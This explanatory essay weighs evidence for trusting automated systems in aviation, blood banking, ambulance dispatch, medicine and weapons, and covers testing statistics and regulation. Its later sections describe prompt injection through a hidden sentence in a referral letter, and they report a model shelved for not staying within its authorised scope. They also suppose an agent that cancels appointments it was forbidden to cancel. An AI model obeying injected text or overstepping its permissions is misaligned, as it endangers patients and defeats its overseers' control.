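Testing would avoid these uncertainties if it could go on for long enough. If software fails at a rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system runs for n hours without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion per hour therefore takes 3 billion failure-free hours. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, that would take 100 years. The world's airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, so at roughly two hours a flight, they would together need almost 40 years.

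Butler and Finelli set a stricter goal of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If a system just met that goal, 10,000 copies running continuously would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using a different kind of statistics. If somebody starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, they would need to have already seen it do so for a billion hours.

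The flaw in the Qantas aircraft's computers shows how easily a realistic test can miss a rare flaw. There was one known case in more than 28 million flight hours, so a test programme of 10,000 hours would have had about a 1 in 2,800 chance of finding it.

One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after developers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the ten-hour goal after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Developers find the most frequent faults early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of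 running.

Every fix also weakens the earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Engineers can regain confidence only by running the changed program for a long time.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write two or more versions of the same program. If each of two versions failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But some inputs are hard for everybody, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. In experiments, extra versions have helped, but much less than they would if failures were independent.

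### Blood and dispatch software are easier to test

A flight control computer may take in new data ten times a second, so even a tiny chance of error each time adds up. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to find one failure in systems that just met their ten-hour reliability goal, if each test took a tenth of a second. It would take 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, 32 years for one with a single input an hour, and 16 days for one with a single input a month. They warned that these figures are optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to run each test and somebody has to check whether each answer is right.

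A laboratory could easily test the basic rule of electronic issue on every possible case. A patient and a unit of blood can each have one of eight combinations of ABO group and D type, which makes 64 pairs. The four yes-or-no checks on the patient's results and sample have 16 possible sets of answers, so there are 1,024 cases in all (64 × 16). The FAA accepts exhaustive testing like this for simple aircraft systems.

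The complete software is harder to test because it also stores a history of samples, results and corrections. An untested combination of samples stopped one hospital from issuing blood to a bleeding patient.

Dispatch software makes many decisions, but each takes seconds or minutes and affects only a few patients. In 2017 the London Ambulance Service took about 5,000 emergency calls a day, or 30,000 in six days. By the 3/n rule, if the software harmed nobody in that time, its rate of harm would be below about 1 in 10,000 calls. This is a weak guarantee, because at that rate the software would harm a patient every two days in London. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million harm-free calls, or 600 days.

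The calculation also assumes that staff recognise every harm and trace it to the software. A plane crash is obvious, but staff may not link a patient's death to a slow response, because the patient might have died anyway. If staff recognise only one harm in five, 30,000 calls with no recorded harm show only that the true rate of harm is below 1 in 2,000 calls (3 / (30,000 × 0.2)). At London's call volume, as many as two or three patients a day could still be harmed.

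Six ordinary days are also a poor guide to New Year's Eve. Calls that arrive together compete for the same vehicles and computer, so they are not independent trials. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a test predicts reliability only if its inputs resemble those in actual use. London's two worst dispatch software failures both depended on conditions that a quiet week would not have produced.

There is a good argument for accepting less proof in health care. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk if it replaces people who often make mistakes, and give robotic surgery as an example. Call handlers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests, so a detector that missed only 15% could save lives. A flight control computer that failed so often would be useless, because pilots rarely fail to keep an aircraft in the air. But a software fault can repeat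 the same mistake on every similar call until somebody notices, whereas people's mistakes are scattered.

### Why machine learning strains these methods

DO-178C depends on a trail from each written requirement to the code that meets it. With machine learning, nobody can write the full requirement. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes complex functions "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements", such as seeing in poor visibility. Engineers can require a camera system to find the runway, but they can't list every pattern of light that counts as one. The training examples supply the missing detail. If they include no snow-covered runways, neither the requirement nor the data determines what the system will do with one.

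Measuring how much of the code the tests run also becomes nearly pointless. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same order for every input, so testing it on one photograph may run almost all of the code. Its behaviour depends on the learned numbers, and engineers can't trace any of their values to a requirement.

All software can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can read a written rule and work out what it will do with a new case, but with a learned system they usually have to try the case and see. EASA (2026), in a paper for an aviation conference, warns that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in where people use them, the quality of the data and the model itself.

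Retraining can change all of the learned numbers at once. If developers retrain a cardiac arrest detector to catch a call it had missed, it may start missing others it used to catch. They can rerun the old tests, but months of safe operation with the earlier version prove little about the new one. The FDA deals with this partly by letting makers of AI medical devices include a plan for future changes, with the tests each change must pass, when they first apply to sell the device.

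The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed while in use, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting. Its 2024 roadmap on AI safety warns that a learning system may adapt "in a manner that degrades performance", as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports. Freezing the system removes that risk and makes its behaviour repeatable, so engineers can test the version that will fly. But freezing doesn't help if conditions change, for example when an airport installs a new kind of runway light.

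### What aviation regulators accept now

Neither American nor European regulators appear to have published a complete method for approving a learned system whose failure could be catastrophic. FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its machine learning work, says that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Yet the principles in FAA (2024), a set of slides on the agency's AI roadmap, include using as much existing regulation as possible and working in small steps. These positions are compatible if the safety targets stay the same and only the evidence for meeting them changes. Another principle is not to personify AI, and the roadmap makes designers and developers responsible for meeting the requirements.

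In practice, an American manufacturer has to negotiate approval with the FAA. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the agency planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early and agree on how to get it approved. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

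EASA, the European regulator, has gone further towards written rules. It sorts AI by how much the human still does:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention |

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. These are generic. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) gives the end of 2027 as the target for the rulemaking. In June 2026 EASA also published draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, along with systems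 that learn by trial and error. The consultation closed on 12 August, according to EASA. All of this is still a proposal or guidance.

EASA wants evidence that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will work, that the system performs well on new data, and that small disturbances don't disrupt it. It also wants monitoring after approval. EASA's conference paper says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that regulators should ask whether the person could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.

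The industry is writing its own standard to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves. A joint committee began work in 2019, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing guidelines on aircraft equipment that uses machine learning.

Until such methods exist, manufacturers can limit what a learned system can do. A camera system might suggest a path to the runway while ordinary software rejects any path that is too steep or too far from the radio beam. Most of the proof then concerns the ordinary software, which engineers can check by the usual methods. This works only if written rules can identify a dangerous answer, as they can with an impossible descent but not with a cardiac arrest that the detector has mistaken for a faint.

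### The law on blood and ambulance software

In the United States, the FDA regulates blood bank software as a medical device of moderate risk. Before selling it, the maker normally has to show that it is as safe and effective as a product already on the market. The maker must analyse hazards, test the software and trace the requirements to the tests, much as aircraft developers do. It must also tell buyers about known faults it hasn't fixed and explain how they affect safety. FDA guidance expects each blood bank to test the software again on its own premises, with its own equipment and procedures. None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate.

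England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses it. The manufacturer and the user organisation must each appoint a clinician as safety officer, keep a log of hazards, rate every hazard by severity and likelihood, and write a report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. They rate likelihood in words such as "low" and "very high", not measured rates. No outside regulator has to approve the report before the software goes live.

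Such paperwork can force managers to face a known problem, but they can still go ahead. The London Ambulance Service switched on its dispatch system in October 1992 despite having its own list of unresolved faults.

The EU's AI Act lists as high-risk AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, design for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but doesn't give a number. For these uses, providers check their own compliance and don't need an independent body to approve the system.

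These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include emergency calls, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems in use before those dates get more time, and many will be exempt until their developers significantly change them.

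The Act covers only software that counts as AI, so it may leave out a fixed triage script whose mistakes are as dangerous as those of a detector trained on data. It does not apply to either in London, because Britain has left the EU.

Most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to AI in aircraft. Article 108 instead requires European lawmakers to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules, and EASA describes its proposed specifications as a response to those requirements. An aviation regulator will therefore still examine a manufacturer's evidence before an aircraft flies, while the provider of a dispatch program can approve its own product.

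### Who has to report a failure, and who investigates

Evidence after a system enters service matters most when nobody could test it fully beforehand. The duty to report varies widely between fields.

| Field | What people must report | Deadline | Main investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately | NTSB |
| EU aviation | Events that could endanger an aircraft or people | 72 hours for staff, then 72 hours for their organisation | National safety investigators for accidents and serious incidents |
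| US blood | Deaths caused by transfusion | As soon as possible, with a written report in 7 days | The hospital or blood bank, with FDA review |
| US blood | Errors that may affect the safety of blood already sent out | 45 days | The hospital or blood bank, with FDA review |
| English ambulances | Deaths and serious harm connected with care | Without delay | The ambulance service |
| High-risk AI in the EU (future duty) | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death | The provider, under a national authority |

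Aviation's reporting duties also cover events in which nobody got hurt. An American operator must report a flight-control failure, and any collision-avoidance order that a crew had to follow to avert a substantial risk of collision. Under international rules, the investigators' purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. They work separately from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator, so they can criticise the regulator, as the NTSB did after the collision over the Potomac.

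British hospitals must report serious errors with blood to the medicines regulator. They also report errors and near misses to SHOT, which is how researchers know that samples from the wrong patient are so common.

Ambulance services have no equivalent of the NTSB. In England, the service usually investigates its own incidents, and a coroner may examine a death. A national health safety body can investigate selected problems, but the government said in 2025 that it would move that body into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects the same services. In the United States, telephone companies must report major 911 outages to the federal communications regulator within hours. That duty concerns the telephone network, so it probably would not cover an ambulance request that disappears between two dispatch programs, as one did in Baltimore.

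The AI Act could expose more of these failures, but its reporting deadlines depend on the provider establishing that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. A company that supplies a call-ranking program would have the program's logs but might never learn which patients died, while the ambulance service might know who died but not that the program had ranked the call too low. Unless somebody routinely compares the two sets of records, neither may realise there is anything to report.

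## Does accepting autopilots commit us to accepting newer AI in similar roles?

Accepting autopilots commits people to accepting newer AI only where the reasons for trusting an autopilot still hold. The argument from precedent has four steps:

1. Machines already make life-or-death decisions.
2. People are right to accept this.
3. Newer uses of AI don't differ from the accepted ones in any way that matters.
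4. So people should accept the newer uses too.

Good evidence supports accepting automation in airliners and blood matching, which have long safety records. The evidence is weaker for ambulance call triage, where nobody counts most of the mistakes. But most of the dispute is about whether the newer uses of AI are similar to these.

Even if the older and newer systems are alike, consistency could lead us to reject the older ones instead of accepting the newer ones. Someone who is certain that a computer should never choose whom to kill might decide that an existing missile-defence gun is wrong too.

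### Who uses the argument

Lazarus (2026), in *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, quotes a doctor whose flight had landed automatically in near-zero visibility. The doctor wrote that "clearly machine has been proven to outperform human" and wondered how soon medicine would handle the hardest diagnoses the same way.

Lazarus, also a doctor, replies that a runway is fixed and the physics of landing is predictable, while a patient's problem may be ambiguous and people may disagree about the goal. This is a good objection for difficult diagnoses, but he goes too far in claiming that medicine never has a moment when the human should step aside entirely because the machine sees better. Electronic issue of blood comes close to being such a moment.

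At a hearing of the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked Verity Coyle of Amnesty International whether she would scrap Phalanx, a gun on Royal Navy ships that can fire at incoming missiles and aircraft without human intervention. She called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and he pointed out that an attacking aircraft would have a person in it. She replied that missile defences already operate under the laws of war. When the chair asked whether she would therefore ban the system, she said she would if it targeted humans. Lord Hamilton's precedent showed that a simple ban might cover a defence that many people want to keep, though it didn't show that other autonomous weapons are acceptable.

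Other people use everyday examples as a warning. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* points out that a self-driving car makes a safety trade-off whenever it chooses its position in a lane, and concludes that such decisions need more scrutiny. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, told the Future of Life Institute that "in many ways we have already surrendered control to machines". People who accept that machines already make decisions can therefore still disagree about whether to welcome it.

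### Saving lives and taking them

Autopilots, triage scripts and blood refrigerators are meant to keep people alive, but a weapon can kill someone while working as intended. Coyle told the committee that leaving the decision to kill to a machine threatens human dignity. If she is right, using such a weapon would wrong the soldiers it killed even if it never hit a civilian.

One reply to the dignity objection is that killing someone with an existing weapon is no more respectful. A gunner who fires a shell at a map reference may know nothing about the people there. This weakens the objection, but it could equally be a reason to restrict the older weapons, as many countries have done with landmines.

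The difference between saving and killing also affects what a machine can safely do when it is uncertain. A blood refrigerator can stay locked while the laboratory runs a test. If a ship's gun holds fire, a missile may hit the ship within seconds, so there is a case for letting the gun act alone. A drone searching a town for enemy fighters can usually wait, and it may kill a civilian if it fires by mistake.

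Suppose 10,000 people live in a town and 100 of them are fighters. A detector that recognises 95% of fighters and correctly clears 99% of civilians would identify 95 fighters and mistake 99 civilians for fighters. The same accuracy would be excellent for detecting cardiac arrests, because a false alarm only sends an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it.

Defensive weapons can also kill people by mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and that the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Military systems cited as precedents for newer AI therefore need a safety case too.

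### When people want different things

Everyone on board an airliner wants it to land safely, but people waiting for ambulances or livers are competing with one another. Software already helps to rank them, so a conflict of interests doesn't by itself rule out using a machine. It does change what the machine's owner has to justify. Engineers can measure whether a landing was safe, but a liver offering scheme also depends on how much a younger patient's later years should count, which no measurement can determine. Someone with the authority to decide this has to do so in a way that people who lose out can challenge.

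Driving involves the same kind of conflict. Suppose a self-driving car is passing a cyclist. If it moves half a metre towards the oncoming traffic, the cyclist's risk of death falls from 4 in a billion to 2, and the risk to the car's passengers rises from 1 in a billion to 2. The total risk falls, but the passengers are worse off. Human drivers usually make this choice without thinking about it, but a manufacturer makes it once for all the cars it sells, and the passengers are its customers.

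Customers may well want a self-driving car to favour them. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) describes earlier research in which people wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, unless they were the ones inside. Regulators could set the trade-off instead, but then they would have to say openly how much risk a passenger should bear for a stranger.

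### A short list of possible actions

A collision avoidance system can give only a few orders, and a blood refrigerator can only open or stay locked, so engineers can study each action in advance. But a language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, can produce almost any answer.

At another hearing of the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), the Dutch AI researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen proposed a way to keep such systems under human control. Under what he called "prior control", people work out beforehand what might happen and tell the machine what to do in each case. He would have humans make any decision that affects human values and that they had not planned for.

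Lord Browne of Ladyton doubted that this would work for systems that can behave differently in seemingly identical circumstances. Designers can partly solve that problem by restricting the output. For example, a hospital could let a language model choose only among four levels of urgency, then compare its choices with what happened to the patients. The model would have no more possible answers than a triage script, although patients could still describe their symptoms in many different ways. Designers therefore largely control this difference, but restricting the model also makes it much less useful.

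### Mistakes that nobody notices

Ambulance services often can't tell whether a slow response caused a death, so mistakes were already going undetected before newer AI. Call triage is a closer precedent for medical AI than the autopilot is, but it is less reassuring because much less is known about its mistakes.

A machine's rare mistakes may also be stranger than human ones. *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, argues that a machine could outperform people almost every time and still fail far more dramatically. Its examples include two pricing programs that pushed the price of a book about flies to $23 million.

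This worry depends on how bad the rare failures are. Suppose a person makes the wrong choice once in 100 cases and a machine once in 10,000. The machine does more harm overall only if its average mistake is more than 100 times as bad as the person's. That is hard to imagine if each mistake can kill at most one patient and the person's mistakes are often fatal, but easier if the system can order an attack or change the treatment of every patient in a hospital.

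The absurd price of the book was at least easy to spot, unlike a language model's fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis.

### An opponent who studies the system

Unlike the fog an autopilot has to handle, an enemy will change its behaviour to make a system fail. Van Diggelen told the committee that opponents will deliberately act in ways the system's training did not cover. Another witness, Gopal Ramchurn, warned that somebody who tampered with the training data could make a system mistake a child with a toy gun for a terrorist. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher who gave evidence at the earlier hearing, said an attacker may change an AI system's behaviour too slightly for its users to notice in time.

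People also attack older systems. Criminals have used ransomware against ambulance and laboratory computers, and false satellite signals mislead aircraft. But the ransomware mostly stopped the computers from working, so staff knew they had to switch to paper.

An attacker may be able to change a language model's decision by hiding instructions in text that the model will process, which is called "prompt injection". For example, a referral letter might contain a hidden sentence telling the model that sorts the letters to mark the patient as routine. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt injection among the known weaknesses of AI agents in health care.

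A good record in ordinary use is weak evidence that a system can withstand such attacks. If one input in a million causes a dangerous failure, a year of normal cases might not include that input, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. People can be deceived too, but a trick that fools one nurse may not fool the next.

### One fault in many places

A software fault can affect every copy at once. Airliners already carry this risk, as the faulty A320 update of 2025 showed, and airlines accept it partly because they can ground the aircraft and reinstall the earlier version within hours. The risk of a shared fault is therefore not a reason to reject all newer AI, but users need another way to do the work until the fault is fixed.

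How mistakes are distributed among patients also matters. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see 20 patients a day and miss a serious illness in 1% of them. Together they would miss 200 cases a day, probably spread across many kinds of patient. A language model used by all 1,000 might also miss 200, but all of them could be among 400 patients whose symptoms its training data covered poorly. Half of that group would get the wrong answer, even though the overall error rate was still 1%. A second opinion from another copy of the same model wouldn't help them.

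### What the precedent supports in war

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

The precedent is strongest for a gun that protects a ship. The gun covers a small area for a short time, it fires at fast objects over the sea, and sailors can switch it off. These features don't justify using a drone to search a town for people who match a description. The drone's opponents will try to fool it, civilians live among its targets, and its owners may never learn whom it killed and may deny that it acted alone. Van Diggelen said it would be very difficult to prove that an enemy had used a weapon in a fully autonomous mode, because software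 doesn't leave a physical trace as a chemical spill does.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a report to the UN Security Council that autonomous drones had tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. But Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute told the Lords committee that it was not clear whether the drones had been operating autonomously. He added that manufacturers tend to advertise full autonomy to win sales and then revise the description after bad publicity.

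The best argument for autonomous weapons is that people are also bad at deciding who should live and die. According to Practical Ethics, Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, said of such decisions that "we're horrible at it". She thought computers might turn out to be much better, and that the ethical question would then be whether it was right to stop them. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion, which machines don't feel.

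But soldiers can also refuse an unethical order, and one person can control only one drone at a time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that both facts limit traditional weapons. A government that wanted to kill civilians would find it easier with weapons that didn't need a soldier's cooperation. Brooks's argument therefore depends on who owns the weapon as well as on how accurately it identifies targets.

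Countries have not agreed that accepting existing weapons commits them to accepting newer ones. International humanitarian law already requires armed forces, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. But on 21 November 2026 the 128 members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument specifically on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

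Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Support had been growing before the conference. During a session in March, the number of states in favour of negotiating from the draft text rose from more than 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations.

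ThePrint reported that the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". That wording could allow more autonomy for a gun at sea than for a drone in a town. It could also let each country decide how much human control is appropriate, so its effect will depend on how precisely the experts define the phrase.

### Language models that advise doctors and patients

A language model that advises a doctor has less formal authority than an autopilot, because the doctor still has to act. But doctors often follow faulty advice, as the trials of human oversight showed, so the model's advisory role is not enough to justify using it. A hospital would need to know how well the doctor and the model perform together.

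A patient who consults a model may have no other adviser. Somebody who describes chest pain to a chatbot and asks whether to call an ambulance is using it for call triage, but without a clinician in the control room who can ring back. The precedent of call triage supports testing a model in this role. It doesn't show that the model will do the job well, because in scripted triage every patient has to answer the same questions, whereas a chatbot may leave the patient to decide what to mention.

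A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford suggests that this matters. In the trial, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical situations and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Some left out important details, and others didn't pick out the right suggestion from the model's answers.

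The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also only imagining that they had symptoms. But the result shows why a model's score on medical cases can't replace a trial with patients.

Medical staff and patients who write online seem to care most about supervision and safety. Nayan and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 discussions of health care AI from 14 medical communities on Reddit between January 2020 and March 2026. They classified 6,514 (54%) as raising questions of security, privacy or trust. Of these, 31.6% were mainly about human oversight, almost 30% about clinical safety, and only 1.7% about personally identifying information. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample. Posting about a risk also doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the technology, and many of the writers were willing to accept health care AI with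 stronger safeguards.

### Agents that can act outside their job

A general-purpose agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An autopilot can be dangerous when flying its own aircraft, but it can't do other tasks, such as emailing the airline or changing another aircraft's route.

An agent's limits may depend partly on whether it follows instructions. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says that in September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

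These tests didn't involve flying or medicine, and they don't show how often the model would have harmed anyone. But a high-stakes system's accuracy matters only if the system stays within its authority. A hospital might let an agent reorder a waiting list but forbid it to cancel appointments. If the agent sometimes cancels them anyway to shorten the list, it isn't safe, however well it ranks patients.

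Engineers can enforce some limits from outside the agent. The hospital could give it an account that cannot cancel anything, just as an aircraft's wiring determines which controls the autopilot can move. With few enough permissions, the agent becomes much more like the older systems and the precedent applies better, but the hospital is then no longer using a general-purpose agent. The wider the agent's access, the less anyone can learn about it from the record of single-purpose machines.

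OpenAI itself made the decision about Astra. An aircraft manufacturer whose autopilot failed a comparable test would also need to satisfy a regulator before its aircraft could carry passengers.

### What people say they would accept

Bigman and Gray tested attitudes in nine studies, most of them with about 240 people recruited online from the United States and Canada. In the first six, each participant read about either a person or a computer making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to have the job.

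| Decision | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-or-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Releasing a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| A drone strike, average of good and bad outcomes | 3.53 | 1.90 |

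Participants preferred the person every time, even when the outcome was good. Their preference was weaker for surgery than for drone strikes, but it was also strong for driving and parole, so a greater objection to machines that kill can't be the whole explanation.

Participants rated the computers as somewhat less able to think than people and much less able to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the preference, but that doesn't prove they caused it. When the researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it claim to feel emotions, its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

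Limiting the computer to advice did more to make it acceptable. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the child's surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by a computer, 32 chose a doctor alone and four chose the computer alone.

How the researchers asked the question also made a large difference. When participants chose between a doctor and a computer that each had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, about 72% chose it. But when separate groups each rated only one of the two, the 95% computer scored lower (2.63) than the 75% doctor (2.94). People may therefore accept a better machine if they can compare it with a human, but passengers and patients seldom can.

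Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) offered a different explanation for the aversion. People in their experiments objected to algorithms because they expected them to add up harms and benefits without regard to other moral considerations. If so, telling people which rules a system follows might reduce the aversion more than making it sound human would.

These studies used invented cases. Bigman and Gray did not ask about autopilots or blood refrigerators, or test whether people dislike computers making decisions with no moral content. So the results can't explain why the same public boards airliners that can land themselves. Passengers may see a landing as a technical task, or they may trust the two pilots.

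Surveys on pilotless flights and driverless ambulances fit the second explanation. The bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017, and 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, while only 17% said they probably would. Barrus, in a journal for emergency dispatchers, describes a study of 1,000 American adults in which half were significantly less willing to ride in a driverless ambulance, even if it carried two paramedics instead of one. So accepting automation with a person in charge may imply very little about accepting it without one.

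None of these findings shows what people ought to accept. People may refuse a pilotless aircraft that is safer than a piloted one, or trust a chatbot that is dangerously wrong. Their attitudes still matter, because an ambulance can't help someone who refuses to get in. Attitudes also matter when a system ranks people, because those who may lose out have a claim to be consulted about the ranking.

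### The cost of saying no

Refusing to use a machine that is safer than people also causes deaths. These deaths are easy to ignore because nobody knows which patients the machine would have saved.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modeled hundreds of scenarios, and the earlier start usually saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. They assumed that the cars would keep improving and that early crashes would not make the public reject them.

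Some cars may already be well past the 10% mark. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The company was assessing its own product, although it publishes much of the data. The distance is also too short to compare death rates. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected with human drivers over that distance.

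In medicine, people often use the same argument against requiring explanations. If doctors insist on a system they can understand, they may reject a more accurate one, and patients may die as a result. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that preferring the accurate but unexplained system may itself be a "lethal prejudice". A diagnosis helps only if the doctor and patient use it well, so the system that scores higher on tests may save fewer people in practice. Finding out which system does better requires trials with real doctors and patients.

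Uncertainty about a new system is a reason to test it, but not necessarily to refuse it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the system would save 40 lives a year and a 30% chance that it would cause 100 extra deaths a year. Adopting it permanently would mean a net loss of two lives a year on average (0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2). If a hospital network instead tries it on a tenth of patients for a year, then adopts it for all of them only if it works, the expected gain over the following nine years is 252 lives (0.7 × 40 × 9). If the system is harmful, the trial causes ten extra deaths, compared with 100 in a year of full use.

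The calculation assumes that a year's trial gives a clear answer and that the network really would switch the system off. Both assumptions are plausible for a program that checks scans, since later tests show which patients were ill. They are much less plausible for a weapon, because an army can't run a controlled trial on an enemy, and neither side may ever count the civilians it killed by mistake.
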